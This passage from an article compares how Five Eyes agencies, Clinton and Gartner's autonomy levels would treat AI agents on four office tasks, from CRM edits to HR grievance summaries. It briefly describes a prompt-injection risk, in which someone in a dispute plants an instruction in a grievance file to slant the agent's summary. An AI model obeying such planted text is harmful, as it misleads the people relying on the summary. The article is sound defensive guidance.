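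### Where the advice differs by task

The positions differ more on other tasks. The table applies each position to four examples. The entries are inferences, since none of the sources discusses these exact tasks.

| Task | Five Eyes agencies | Clinton | Gartner's May 2026 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a customer's public address | Suitable | Suitable, with limits on what the agent can do after reading web pages | Observe |
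| Draft the renewal email | Suitable if the firm considers the contract non-sensitive | Suitable, if a person sends it | Advise |
| Change 50 contract dates in the CRM | Not a first task, and only with approval | Suitable, if the firm limits and logs the changes | Act with approval |
| Summarise an HR grievance | Unsuitable | Depends on the four answers | Observe |

Gartner's levels don't fit the renewal task perfectly. An agent at the "advise" level has no write access to any system, and saving a draft in the account manager's mailbox is a write. Under a strict reading of that level, she would have to copy the text into the email herself.

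The bulk change shows a problem with approving every action. Under Gartner's third level, the account manager would have to approve 50 changes one at a time, and she would probably stop reading them carefully. A better approach would be to show her one list of the old and new dates and let her approve exactly those changes, with a backup in case she misses an error. Or the agent could prepare a spreadsheet for her to check and upload with the CRM's import function, so the agent never needs permission to change records.

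HR case work is harder to make safe. The agencies would exclude it because the data is sensitive, and Gartner's browser advice supports excluding it too. Clinton's questions reveal a less obvious problem. A grievance file is untrusted by Clinton's definition, even if it contains only internal documents, because the people in the dispute wrote some of them and one of those people might plant an instruction to make the agent's summary more favourable.

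An agent could also do harm here without an attacker, for example by opening the wrong employee's file or putting someone's medical details into a summary for their manager. The firm can't undo either disclosure. The agencies' rule is therefore more convincing for HR cases than for renewal emails. HR staff could still use an agent to draft a standard letter with blanks for the names and details, because that doesn't require access to the HR system.
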